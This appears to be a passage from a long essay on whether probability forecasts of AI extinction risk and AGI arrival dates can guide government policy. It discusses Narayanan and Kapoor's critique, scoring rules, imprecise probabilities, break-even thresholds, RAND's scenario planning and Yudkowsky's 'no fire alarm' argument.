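Several of titotal's other reasons concern how people think about rare events. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might put the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower.

Estimates that multiply a long chain of probabilities can also mislead. In 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed Trump had to survive six stages, with a 50% chance at each (0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%). Trump won the nomination. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring the connection between the stages, since a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. Estimates of AI risk often have the same form, and disagreements about each step compound. Suppose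 two people break a catastrophe into five steps, and one gives each step an 80% chance while the other gives each 20%. Their totals are 33% and 0.03%, which differ by a factor of about a thousand, although neither person holds an extreme view on any single step.

People also copy each other's estimates. If a prominent researcher guesses 5%, others may choose a similar number, and their agreement can look like independent support. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the errors mostly push estimates up, because people who find AI alarming are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. The XPT gives this some support. About 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community especially concerned with existential risk. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quoted these figures from the tournament's report.

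However, people who go to such meetups may have good reasons for their estimates, and titotal also lists errors that lower estimates, such as assuming that the future will resemble the present or avoiding frightening information. Silver's estimate was far too low. There is good evidence that estimates of extinction risk from AI are unreliable, but not much evidence that they are systematically too high.

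### Two forecasters and a hundred million questions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record cannot substitute for an explanation of her estimate, since a good record of forecasting elections would not make anyone believe her about aliens. They also argue that ordinary scoring cannot show whether she exaggerates small risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two forecasters, F and G. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F reports every probability as it is. G does the same, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even an event with a chance of one in a million. They calculate that F and G would each have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, for F to have a 95% chance of the better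 average score.

The numbers are so large because G loses so little. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. If ε is her floor of 0.01, her extra penalty averages about ε²/4, or 0.000025, per question under the logarithmic rule. In the example, F and G also answer different questions, so one of them may simply have drawn an easier set. (Narayanan and Kapoor drop the constant factors. Keeping them gives about two billion and two trillion.)

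Tournaments usually set everyone the same questions, which removes most of this luck. F and G then have identical scores except where the true probability p is below ε. Under the logarithmic rule, if such an event does not happen, G's penalty is higher than F's by about ε − p. If it does happen, F's is higher than G's by ln(ε/p). Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which they tie, G's penalty minus F's has

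Mean ≈ ∫₀^ε [(ε − p) − p ln(ε/p)] dp = ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4

Variance ≈ ∫₀^ε [(ε − p)² + p ln²(ε/p)] dp ≈ ε²/4

The first part of the variance comes to ε³/3, which is small enough to ignore. For F to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead, the mean has to be 1.645 standard errors above zero, so the number of questions is

N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 2.7 × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000.

The same calculation for the Brier rule gives about 81,000 events. Both figures are approximate because they depend on the few very unlikely events that happen. Of 108,000 events, about 1,080 have a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those happen. Both figures are far below a hundred million but still out of reach, since the tournament behind Friedman and colleagues' study of rounding covered only 380 questions in four years.

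Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates small risks. Most of the 108,000 questions are wasted on events that aren't rare. If every question had a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough, and fewer still would reveal gross exaggeration. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chances are one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, whereas if 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one. But it is hard to find 300 rare events similar enough to human extinction from AI for the result to be relevant, so scoring these forecasts runs into the same lack of a reference class.

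Scoring rules penalize underestimating a risk much more than overestimating it. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters with a wide range of estimates will therefore report the high end, though they note that, strictly speaking, the rules reward reporting the average of those estimates. If someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the average is 3.4%, while the middle value is 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the middle value is closer to what people mean by their "true belief". But anyone who had to bet on the event or insure against it would need the average, so it is hard to call 3.4% inflated.

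Another problem is that nobody can wait until 2100 to score these forecasts. Researchers have instead tried rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. For forecasts about the effects of Covid policies, this worked about as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor object that because the XPT medians are now public, a forecaster could score well by repeating them with small changes.

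### From extinction to arrival dates

Narayanan and Kapoor object only to basing policy on current forecasts of extinction, and critics sometimes take their objection to be broader. They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that a unique event can in principle be given a probability. They don't object to companies or academics forecasting extinction, and they say that better evidence could in theory make such forecasts fit for policy, though they don't expect it.

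Narayanan and Kapoor also want more forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects, and accept that a good record on these is evidence of future accuracy. But they worry that the milestones that can be scored may not mean much. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure because the question defined parity by exams in maths, physics and computer science, but they thought the forecast was almost useless for policy.

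So the argument applies only in part to AI timelines. The lack of a sound theory is directly relevant, since the brain-based models under criticism estimate what AGI would require. Forecasters of arrival dates also rely heavily on judgment. The scarcity of past cases is less of a problem, because forecasters can extrapolate from earlier technologies and years of benchmark results, although none of these has led to AGI.

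The two-forecaster problem hardly applies to most disputes about dates, because they concern middling probabilities. Suppose that unrelated events each have a true chance of 30%, and that one forecaster always says 30% while another always says 50%. After both have forecast the same 57 or so events, the first has a 95% chance of having the better Brier score. The problem becomes serious again for very small probabilities, such as "a 0.1% chance of AGI next year".

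### Justifying a rule to those who bear its cost

A government has to justify the probabilities it acts on. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, where the people and companies who benefit from open models could fairly ask why they should give them up. Telling them that forecasters put the risk at 3% would be a poor answer if the forecasters could not explain how they reached that number.

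On this principle, even a correct estimate might not be good enough, because nobody could show the people affected that it was correct. The principle also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor say little about whether forecasters underestimate the risk. They place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and nobody is using a low estimate to justify them.

Narayanan and Kapoor fear that drastic measures will seem necessary once people accept a number. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk of extinction means an expected loss of tens of millions of lives, which is enough to support stopping AI development altogether. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes almost any probability of extinction an overriding concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell makes it rational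 to believe in God.

Numbers don't always make people's views clearer, either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people who put the chance about a thousand times lower. When Rabi asked Fermi for a number, Fermi's answer of 10% was useful because they both understood it in the same way.

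The principle is hard to apply because a government that permits a dangerous technology exposes people to a risk that many of them reasonably reject, and they could ask for a justification too. One answer is that the state itself imposes a restriction, while the risk comes from someone else. That will only satisfy people who already think that limits on freedom need more justification than exposure to danger.

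### Uncertainty about the effects of restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor end the 2024 essay by rejecting restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A commenter objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that restrictions would raise it. The commenter agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but asked why they shouldn't also have to do some good if it is high. Hickman's question about how much more dangerous restrictions would make things raises the same problem.

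In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in the hands of a few. They argue that if many products depended on the same model, a flaw in it would expose all of them, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only staff at a few companies would have the access that safety research requires. And if a model leaked, a society that had relied on secrecy would have few other defences.

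These arguments are sensible, but they rest on analogy and judgment, with no better reference class or theory behind them than the extinction estimates have. The 2025 essay concedes that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size, which fits the evidence better than the earlier statement that restrictions are likely to increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions, so they can consistently hold that nobody has justified the restrictions. But it doesn't follow that restrictions would make extinction more likely.

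### From probabilities to the burden of a rule

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves forecast that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly to new technology. They call this their median outcome but say they have not tried to quantify probabilities. A median is a statement about probability, however, so a reader could fairly ask what chance they give to much faster change. One of the later essays they list in *At a glance*, from June 2026, is titled "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't", which is a prediction with no date or probability. In another, from May 2025, they deny that any threshold of capability will lead to sudden effects. If that is right, the date of AGI matters much less to governments than forecasters suppose.

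Their more recent work focuses less on whether a probability is reliable and more on how heavy a burden a rule imposes. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on expected harm that nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who would not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. They require stronger justification for rules with more of these features.

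They do not rule out precaution. Voluntary testing of models before release ranks low on their scale, and they think it could give defenders useful time to prepare. They accept that limiting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, but note that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. To limit access for longer, a government would need to license models and restrict open ones, which they consider far more burdensome. They would rather it worked on resilience, such as better cyberdefences for hospitals and power grids and better screening of synthetic biology orders, which would help across a wide range of risk estimates.

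This position is easier to defend than the one they took in 2024, because they now ask for evidence in proportion to the burden instead of dismissing every estimate of extinction. Officials would still need at least a rough idea of how likely the harm is, as would the minister deciding on the $50 million programme.

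## The case for ranges and scenarios instead of one set of probabilities

Officials can use a rough idea of how likely something is without an exact figure. Some writers on AI timelines therefore take a position between the forecasters and their critics. They think the evidence makes some arrival dates more plausible than others but is too weak to single out one probability for each date. On this view, a forecaster should report the full range of probability distributions that the evidence allows, and a government should look for plans that would work across that range.

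### Broad forecasts and imprecise ones

A forecast can be broad and still be precise. Lifland's August forecast for the automated coder was spread over decades, yet it had an exact median. Someone with an imprecise probability doesn't commit to an exact figure. Her belief is a set of distributions, and she may say only that the chance of AGI by 2035 is between 20% and 60%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* uses two coins to explain one argument for giving ranges of probability. Someone has watched the first coin land heads about half the time in a hundred tosses, and knows nothing about the second. If she has to give each coin a single probability of heads, she will probably say 50% for both, although she has much better grounds for the first answer. With imprecise probabilities, she can say 50% for the first coin and give the whole range from 0% to 100%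 for the second.

Defenders of single numbers reply that the two answers already differ in how much new evidence would change them. One more toss will hardly change her estimate for the first coin, but may change her estimate for the second a lot. That is true, but someone who reads "30% by 2035" in a newspaper can't tell how easily new evidence would change that number.

Anthony DiGiovanni made a similar argument in an online exchange with the *AI 2027* forecasters. If he were asking himself what median felt right for one of a model's inputs, and had no good reason to prefer 40 or 50, he argued that he should keep both numbers and everything in between. He doubted that intuition could do better, because people who forecast AGI get little feedback and continue to disagree with one another. When someone objected that he was rejecting probabilities for unprecedented events, he replied that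 he wanted probabilities, but less precise ones, with a range that widens as precedents become scarcer.

One of the *AI 2027* forecasters agreed that nobody could determine the model's inputs precisely. They still thought the work was worthwhile, because it gave people a new framework for thinking about timelines and showed the team's reasoning more openly than a description in words would have. DiGiovanni answered that if the team's beliefs were imprecise, a range would show them even more openly, and he seems right. The AI Futures Project partly provides such a range by publishing Kokotajlo's and Lifland's distributions side by side, though each distribution is exact.

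### Choosing a plan with three timelines

A range is harder to act on than a single distribution. A ministry might accept three timelines for AGI and have no reason to prefer any of them. The early timeline gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, 35% for 2031 to 2045, and 15% for later or never. The middle timeline gives 25%, 45% and 30%, and the late one gives 5%, 35% and 60%. The ministry can afford one of four plans. The table shows invented values for each plan, in billions of dollars.

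| Plan | Value if AGI arrives by 2030 / in 2031–2045 / later or never | Expected value, early timeline | Expected value, middle timeline | Expected value, late timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme of safeguards | 10 / 3 / −2 | 5.75 | 3.25 | 0.35 |
| Permanent testing institute | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4.20 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| University research | 0 / 4 / 7 | 2.45 | 3.90 | 5.60 |
| Emergency stockpile | 5 / 1 / 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

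The first expected value, for instance, is 0.50 × 10 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.15 × (−2) = 5.75. A ministry with only one timeline would choose the plan with the highest figure in that timeline's column, which would be the crash programme, the institute or university research, depending on the timeline.

A ministry with all three timelines could choose the plan whose lowest expected value is highest. That plan is the institute, which has an expected value of at least 3.75 on every timeline. Another rule, maximality, rejects a plan only if some other plan has a higher expected value on every timeline. The ministry would then reject the stockpile, because the institute has a higher expected value in all three columns, even though the stockpile would be worth more if AGI did arrive by 2030. Maximality permits any of the other three plans and doesn't help the ministry choose among them.

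*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares these rules and several others using a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. A gambler can take one of six bets. If he settles on a single probability, his choice depends heavily on an arbitrary guess, since one bet is best below 40%, another between 40% and 67%, and a third above that. Maximality leaves him with four of the six bets, while the worst-case rule picks one that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

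At every probability in the range, some other bet has a higher expected value than the safe one. At 40%, for example, two of the others have an expected value of 2.40. A gambler who follows the worst-case rule therefore gives up some expected value in return for protection against misjudging the coin's chance of heads. The loss is small near 40% but much larger near either end of the range.

### Who sets the edges

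If "30%" is too exact, "20% to 60%" is suspect too, since the evidence is unlikely to show that 20% is reasonable and 19% is not. Giving each end its own range doesn't solve the problem, because those ranges would also have exact ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's practical answer is to use the simplest description of belief that serves the purpose, and to accept that any description will simplify.

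That answer is less satisfying when funding depends on which extreme timelines are included. If the ministry dropped the early timeline as implausible, the worst-case rule would favour university research over the institute, by 3.90 to 3.75. Whoever chooses the acceptable timelines can therefore decide which plan wins, without having to claim that one timeline is more likely than another.

DiGiovanni admitted that he had no exact rule for setting the limits of a range. He was willing to exclude a median of 2060 for AGI because his impression that AI was progressing too fast for that rested on research he had read and on cautious projections. So he relied on judgment too, but for coarser distinctions, and it is much easier to tell 2030 from 2060 than from 2032.

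Someone who uses a range of probabilities still has to make a judgment, because they can learn from evidence only if they rule out some probabilities at the start. A range from 0% to 100% will normally stay that wide after any amount of ordinary evidence. Evidence that favours early AGI raises every probability strictly between 0% and 100%, but the range includes some so low that they remain close to zero.

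Ranges are also difficult to score. Mathematicians have proved that no single-number scoring rule can reward honest ranges as strictly as the Brier and logarithmic rules reward honest probabilities. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a chance of "5% to 90%" will rarely look foolish, and it is hard to show that she should have said 20% to 60%. This is a serious drawback in a field that already lacks a track record. A commenter on *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules*, an online discussion, would first try a compromise. The forecaster would give a single probability and say how easily it could change, for example "30%, but one surprising result could double it". Others could score the 30%, and readers would learn how much evidence lay behind it.

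### Whether ranges leave too much open

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people never have imprecise probabilities. A version of his argument uses two bets. Suppose Dan thinks the chance of AGI by 2040 is somewhere between 10% and 80%. The first bet costs him $10 if AGI arrives by then and pays him $15 if it doesn't. Its expected value runs from −$5 to $12.50, so maximality allows him to refuse it. The second bet pays him $15 if AGI arrives by 2040 and costs him $10 if it doesn't. Its expected value runs from −$7.50 to $10, so he may refuse that too. But if he had taken both, he would have made $5 whatever happened.

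Governments could easily make this mistake. One department might decline to insure against early AGI, and another might decline to prepare for late AGI. Each could have a defensible reason, even though the two measures together would have been worth their cost whether AGI came early or late.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several replies. Some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid Dan to refuse both bets, as Elga later acknowledged, though at least one of them gives odd advice in other cases. Other philosophers think a rule can be reasonable if it merely permits him to refuse both. Even if no good rule existed, that would show only that imprecise beliefs are hard to act on, not that they are wrong. Governments can also address the problem in practice by considering related decisions together. If Dan considers both bets at once, taking both is better than refusing both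 at every probability, so maximality rules out refusing both.

A range of probabilities won't help the ministry choose between the crash programme, the institute and university research. Bradley, a philosopher who favours imprecise probabilities and has applied them to climate policy, calls his conclusions about such decisions "largely negative", because choosing under severe uncertainty is bound to be difficult. A range can stop officials from treating a guess as a finding, but they may still have to decide on other grounds.

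### *Broad Timelines* and the argument for early dates

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) recommends a single but very wide distribution. He defines transformative AI loosely, as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

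Ord's main reason is that well-informed people still disagree. Anyone with a narrow distribution has to believe that he sees things more clearly than most of the others, and about half the people who believe that must be mistaken. Forecasters who are famous for early dates often have wide distributions too. In March, Ord divided one of Kokotajlo's forecasts by US presidential term. It gave a 28% chance to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to anything later. By that forecast, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

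Ord warns ministers against using uncertainty as an excuse to pick whichever credible date they like best. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because it probably won't. He also warns against waiting for the experts to agree, since by then only crude measures may be left.

Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival, but he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field. A book needs about five years to have much influence. Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the possibility of early arrival reduces the book's expected value by 20%. He adds that if AI arrives in 2035, the world could by then have different leading companies, a different balance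 of power and a public much angrier about unemployment, so plans tailored to today's politics may be useless.

A commenter on Ord's post agreed that timelines should be broad but still thought most people should focus on early dates, because work there has more leverage, meaning it does more good if the date it assumes turns out to be right. The commenter argued that early arrival is more neglected and more dangerous, and that it is easier to plan for because less will have changed. Work aimed at early dates also tends to remain useful if AI arrives late, while the reverse is less often true.

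Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questioned this argument two months before Ord's post. It recommends considering the probability of each timeline separately from the leverage of work on it, and gives reasons to favour later dates. One reason is that the expected value of the future may be higher if AI takes longer to arrive. However, Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that a longer wait may also make autocracies more likely to lead AI development, which would make the future worse. Delaney thinks the reasons for focusing on early dates are slightly stronger, and tentatively suggests planning around the date by which a forecaster gives AI a 30% chance of having arrived. On the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord used, that would be early in 2029.

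If the chance of AI arriving within five years is 20%, as Ord estimates, work that helps only in that case has to do more than four times as much good there as other work does if AI arrives later to be the better choice, since 0.20 × 4 = 0.80 × 1. If the chance is 50%, it has to do only slightly more good. The commenter gave about 50% for the next five years, but for a different milestone from Ord's, the full automation of AI research. Someone who accepts any probability between 20% and 50%, and thinks the work would do twice as much good, cannot tell from this calculation which work to choose.

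People don't all have to plan for the same date. Delaney suggests that staff at the leading AI companies and in key government jobs should concentrate on very early dates, and high-school students on later ones. A ministry that can split its budget could plan for both, although some choices, such as whether to license AI developers, are harder to split.

### Break-even probabilities

Sometimes officials can make a decision without choosing a probability, because every reasonable estimate falls on the same side of a threshold. A precaution is worth its cost, on average, when the probability of the danger multiplied by the loss averted is greater than the cost. The threshold is therefore

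Break-even probability = cost of the precaution / loss it would avert if the danger is real.

The 5% threshold for the $50 million programme in an earlier example comes from this formula. US federal guidance from 2003 recommends the same kind of reasoning to regulators who can't put a figure on a rule's benefits, asking how small the benefits could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, has defended this approach. It suits rules against terrorism, for example, where an agency may know what a security measure costs but have little idea how many attacks it will prevent. But the threshold is useful only if the agency knows something about the range in which the true figure lies.

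Consider an invented AI catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. A government can choose either, both or neither of two precautions, each of which would avert 5% of the loss, or $50 billion. The first costs $2 billion, so it is worth buying if the chance of the catastrophe is above 2 / 50 = 4%. The second costs $0.1 billion, so it is worth buying above 0.1 / 50 = 0.2%. Suppose that credible estimates run from 0.4% to 12%, which is close to the range between the XPT's median superforecaster estimate of extinction and its upper-quartile expert estimate. Everyone in that range should support the $0.1 billion precaution. Their disagreement matters only for the $2 billion one, which depends on whether the chance is above or below 4%.

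The two decision rules treat the $2 billion precaution differently. Maximality permits the government to buy it or not, because buying is better at 12% and worse at 0.4%. The worst-case rule depends on what officials count. If they count the whole loss, the worst case is a 12% chance of catastrophe, where the expected cost is $120 billion without the precaution and $116 billion with it, so they should buy it. If they count only gains and losses relative to doing nothing, the worst case for buying is an expected loss of $1.8 billion, at 0.4%, while doing nothing is zero by definition, so they should not buy it. Both ways of counting sound cautious, so people can pick the one that suits them.

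The thresholds also depend on how well the precautions work, which may be as uncertain as the danger. If each averted only 1% of the loss, the $2 billion precaution would require at least a 20% chance of catastrophe to be justified, and nobody whose estimate falls within the range would support it. The cheaper one would require at least a 1% chance, so it would now be in dispute. A precaution that might make matters worse has no useful threshold until officials can say whether it is more likely to help or do harm. People who agree about every probability may still disagree enormously about how great a loss human extinction would be.

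### RAND's scenarios and triggers

In the RAND report that also recommended conditional forecasts, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AI forecasts mainly to build scenarios. Defence planners plan for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would matter a great deal and needs preparation. Sarma and colleagues want agencies to plan for AGI the same way and to include early arrival among their scenarios. They rate trends in computing power and investment, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, as robust signals, but they give specific dates a low rating.

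The report says that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of its prose from the researchers' outlines, and that the researchers checked and revised it. They found invented references, outdated facts and overconfident claims in the drafts, and each of them separately checked every citation in the final manuscript. Readers should know this, but the AI drafting matters less for the recommendations than it would for new data, because the report reviews published work and people can judge its advice on the reasons it gives.

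Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timing. Technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems, ways of tracking their abilities and forums for international coordination would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if transformative AI is coming soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes that it isn't. Officials who adopt a policy that depends on timing should state their assumption and when they will review it.

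Sarma and colleagues also suggest different timing for different kinds of policy. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, before companies release it, and should assume the earlier of the plausible timelines. This is close to a worst-case rule, and they defend it by arguing that building a testing system too early is much less harmful than being surprised by a dangerous ability. Support for research and computing infrastructure should continue whatever the forecasts are. Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, but governments need to build the benefit and retraining systems years in advance.

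The report proposes triggers for reassessing plans. Planners would have to revise any scenario that assumed a late arrival if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automated more than half of AI research. However, Sarma and colleagues advise against committing in advance to a particular response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, and none of these events changed policy much on its own. People can rarely tell beforehand which threshold will matter, and they argue about what it means once AI has crossed it.

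### Cheap policies and costly ones

A critic can fairly object that the policies that work on every timeline tend to be cheap ones. Few people oppose testing AI systems or hiring experts who understand them. The main disagreement is over measures such as licensing developers, restricting open models or halting development, and a range of probabilities is often not enough to decide whether to adopt them. RAND's classification supports the objection. The policies it lists for every timeline are largely ways to build knowledge and expertise, while strict safety rules are on the list that depends on timing. Support for computing infrastructure is an expensive exception, but governments have reasons to pay for it that have little to do with the risks of AI.

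Planners can sometimes narrow the dispute by buying a costly measure in stages. Say the $2 billion precaution consists of $0.1 billion of preparation now and $1.9 billion of action later, which the government takes only if a warning sign appears. The sign appears in 90% of the cases where catastrophe is coming and in 10% of the cases where it isn't. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the staged precaution breaks even (in billions of dollars) when

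0.9 × 50p = 0.1 + 1.9 × [0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)],

which gives p ≈ 0.67%. The original threshold was 4%, so someone who puts the chance at 1% would reject the full precaution but should support the staged one. With a poorer sign that appeared in only half of the dangerous cases, the threshold would be about 1.2%.

The staged plan works only if the sign is reasonably reliable and comes early enough for the $1.9 billion of action, and nobody knows whether there will be such a sign for AI. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time.

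## The case that requiring measurement leads to neglect

Some people would object even to a staged plan, which lets a government begin preparing before anyone has a reliable estimate of the danger. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends dismissing long-range forecasts made with low confidence and argues that existential risk distracts from harms people can already observe. This comes close to a measurement requirement, a rule that a risk gets attention or action only once someone has quantified it. Institutions can follow such a rule without stating it.

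Critics think the rule makes institutions neglect some of the gravest risks. Set out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. Some grave risks give no reliable number before they strike.
2. Institutions rank problems by what they have measured.
3. Institutions therefore treat a risk they have not measured as though it were zero.
4. Acting late costs more than acting early.

If all four are true, an institution that insists on numbers will sometimes ignore a grave danger until dealing with it is very expensive or impossible.

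The premise hardest to dispute is that some grave risks cannot be reliably quantified in advance, which people on both sides accept. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to disregard current estimates of extinction risk, but they concede early in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that concrete evidence of such a risk may come too late.

### The McNamara fallacy

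The claim that institutions overlook what they can't measure is often illustrated with Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, who tried to manage the Vietnam War through statistics. In October 1971, Daniel Yankelovich, who studied public opinion, told a conference of sales and marketing executives that McNamara's method had many strengths but also a dangerous weakness. He said people first measure whatever is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. They then disregard everything else or give it an arbitrary value, which he called "artificial and misleading". Next they presume that what is hard to measure isn't very important, which he called blindness, and finally they say that it doesn't exist, which he called suicide. A magazine printed his account a month later, and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Daniel Yankelovich* reproduces it.

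In early 1962, McNamara was listing metrics for tracking the Vietnam War. Brigadier General Edward Lansdale reportedly told him to add an "x-factor", and McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. When Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, McNamara erased it and said sarcastically that he couldn't measure it.

Leaving out a benefit because nobody can measure it can change a decision, as a hypothetical example shows. An agency can afford one of two programmes, which cost the same. The first, flood barriers, would avert an expected $30 million of damage. The second would avert $1 billion of damage from a new hazard if the hazard is real, and credible estimates of that chance run from 1% to 10%. Nobody can defend a single figure, so the agency leaves the benefit blank and builds the barriers. It has in effect used an estimate of zero, although everyone involved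 thinks the second programme is worth at least $10 million and perhaps $100 million. The barriers are the wrong choice only if the chance is above 3%, because the second programme's expected benefit then exceeds $30 million.

Institutions can also neglect a risk by measuring something else instead. American officials measured progress in Vietnam partly by counting enemy dead, but the counts were inaccurate, and a guerrilla force with wide support could suffer heavy losses and keep fighting. Some cancer researchers have similarly criticised trials that measure how long a treatment keeps a tumour from growing, when patients care about how long and how well they live. An AI regulator that had no way to measure whether people could lose control of a system might instead count how often the system refuses dangerous requests. A high refusal rate could reassure people despite being weak evidence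 about the risk of losing control.

These examples show that measurement can mislead institutions, but not how often it does. Yankelovich was warning executives and had not compared institutions that rely heavily on numbers with others that don't. In his second step, he objected to giving arbitrary values to what people can't measure as well as to ignoring it, so someone who agrees with him can't fill in the agency's blank with 5% without a reason.

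### Attention without a number

The premise that institutions treat unmeasured risks as zero is the weakest of the four. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability, but hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) noted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that people had discussed the question at the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament.

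A defender of the premise can reply that many estimates of extinction risk were already circulating, so the Statement's success doesn't show that a risk can win attention when nobody has put a number on it. It is also easy for politicians to mention the risk in a speech, and they might still give it nothing in the budget. Both replies are fair, but they support only a weaker premise, that a risk without a number tends to get less money and effort than it would with one. This is plausible, but showing that it is true would require comparing similar risks that differ mainly in whether anyone has measured them.

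### No fire alarm

An institution may also accept that a risk is real but put off acting until the evidence improves. In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people who wait for a clear sign that AGI is near will never get one. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at the time worked on keeping advanced AI under human control.

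He starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. A student alone in the room responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. In groups of three real students, five groups out of eight did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If the students had each decided independently, the chance that at least one member of a group would respond would have been

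1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to seem calm while checking how the others are reacting, and everyone sees calm people. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but people leave when they hear one because they know nobody will think them foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky argues that AGI won't have an alarm like this because people will be able to explain away every sign. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for machines than it had looked. He also argues that people can't count on experts to notice in time. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky also cites Fermi's doubts about a chain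 reaction in 1939, although the 10% chance Fermi gave it was not clearly a mistake. Leading AI researchers had said they would be convinced AGI was close when they could see how to build it with current tools, no longer found their own work difficult, and were impressed by how intelligent their systems seemed. Yudkowsky thinks AGI would have more or less arrived by then.

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who was sceptical of the danger, proposed agreeing on warning signs, which he called canaries. A commenter on *New article from Oren Etzioni* pointed out that these would help only if there was ample time between the first one and AGI. Researchers have not since agreed on a sign, or even on whether AGI has already arrived.

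However, Yudkowsky blames the delay on the fear of looking foolish rather than on a missing number. He asks readers who feel too uncertain to act to imagine that everyone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and that everyone agrees on what to do at 50%. If acting would then feel comfortable, uncertainty isn't what holds them back, since AGI is no more certain in the imagined case. So abolishing the measurement requirement might not make institutions act any sooner. A number that everyone accepted might even work as a fire alarm, though Yudkowsky doubts that people will ever agree on one.

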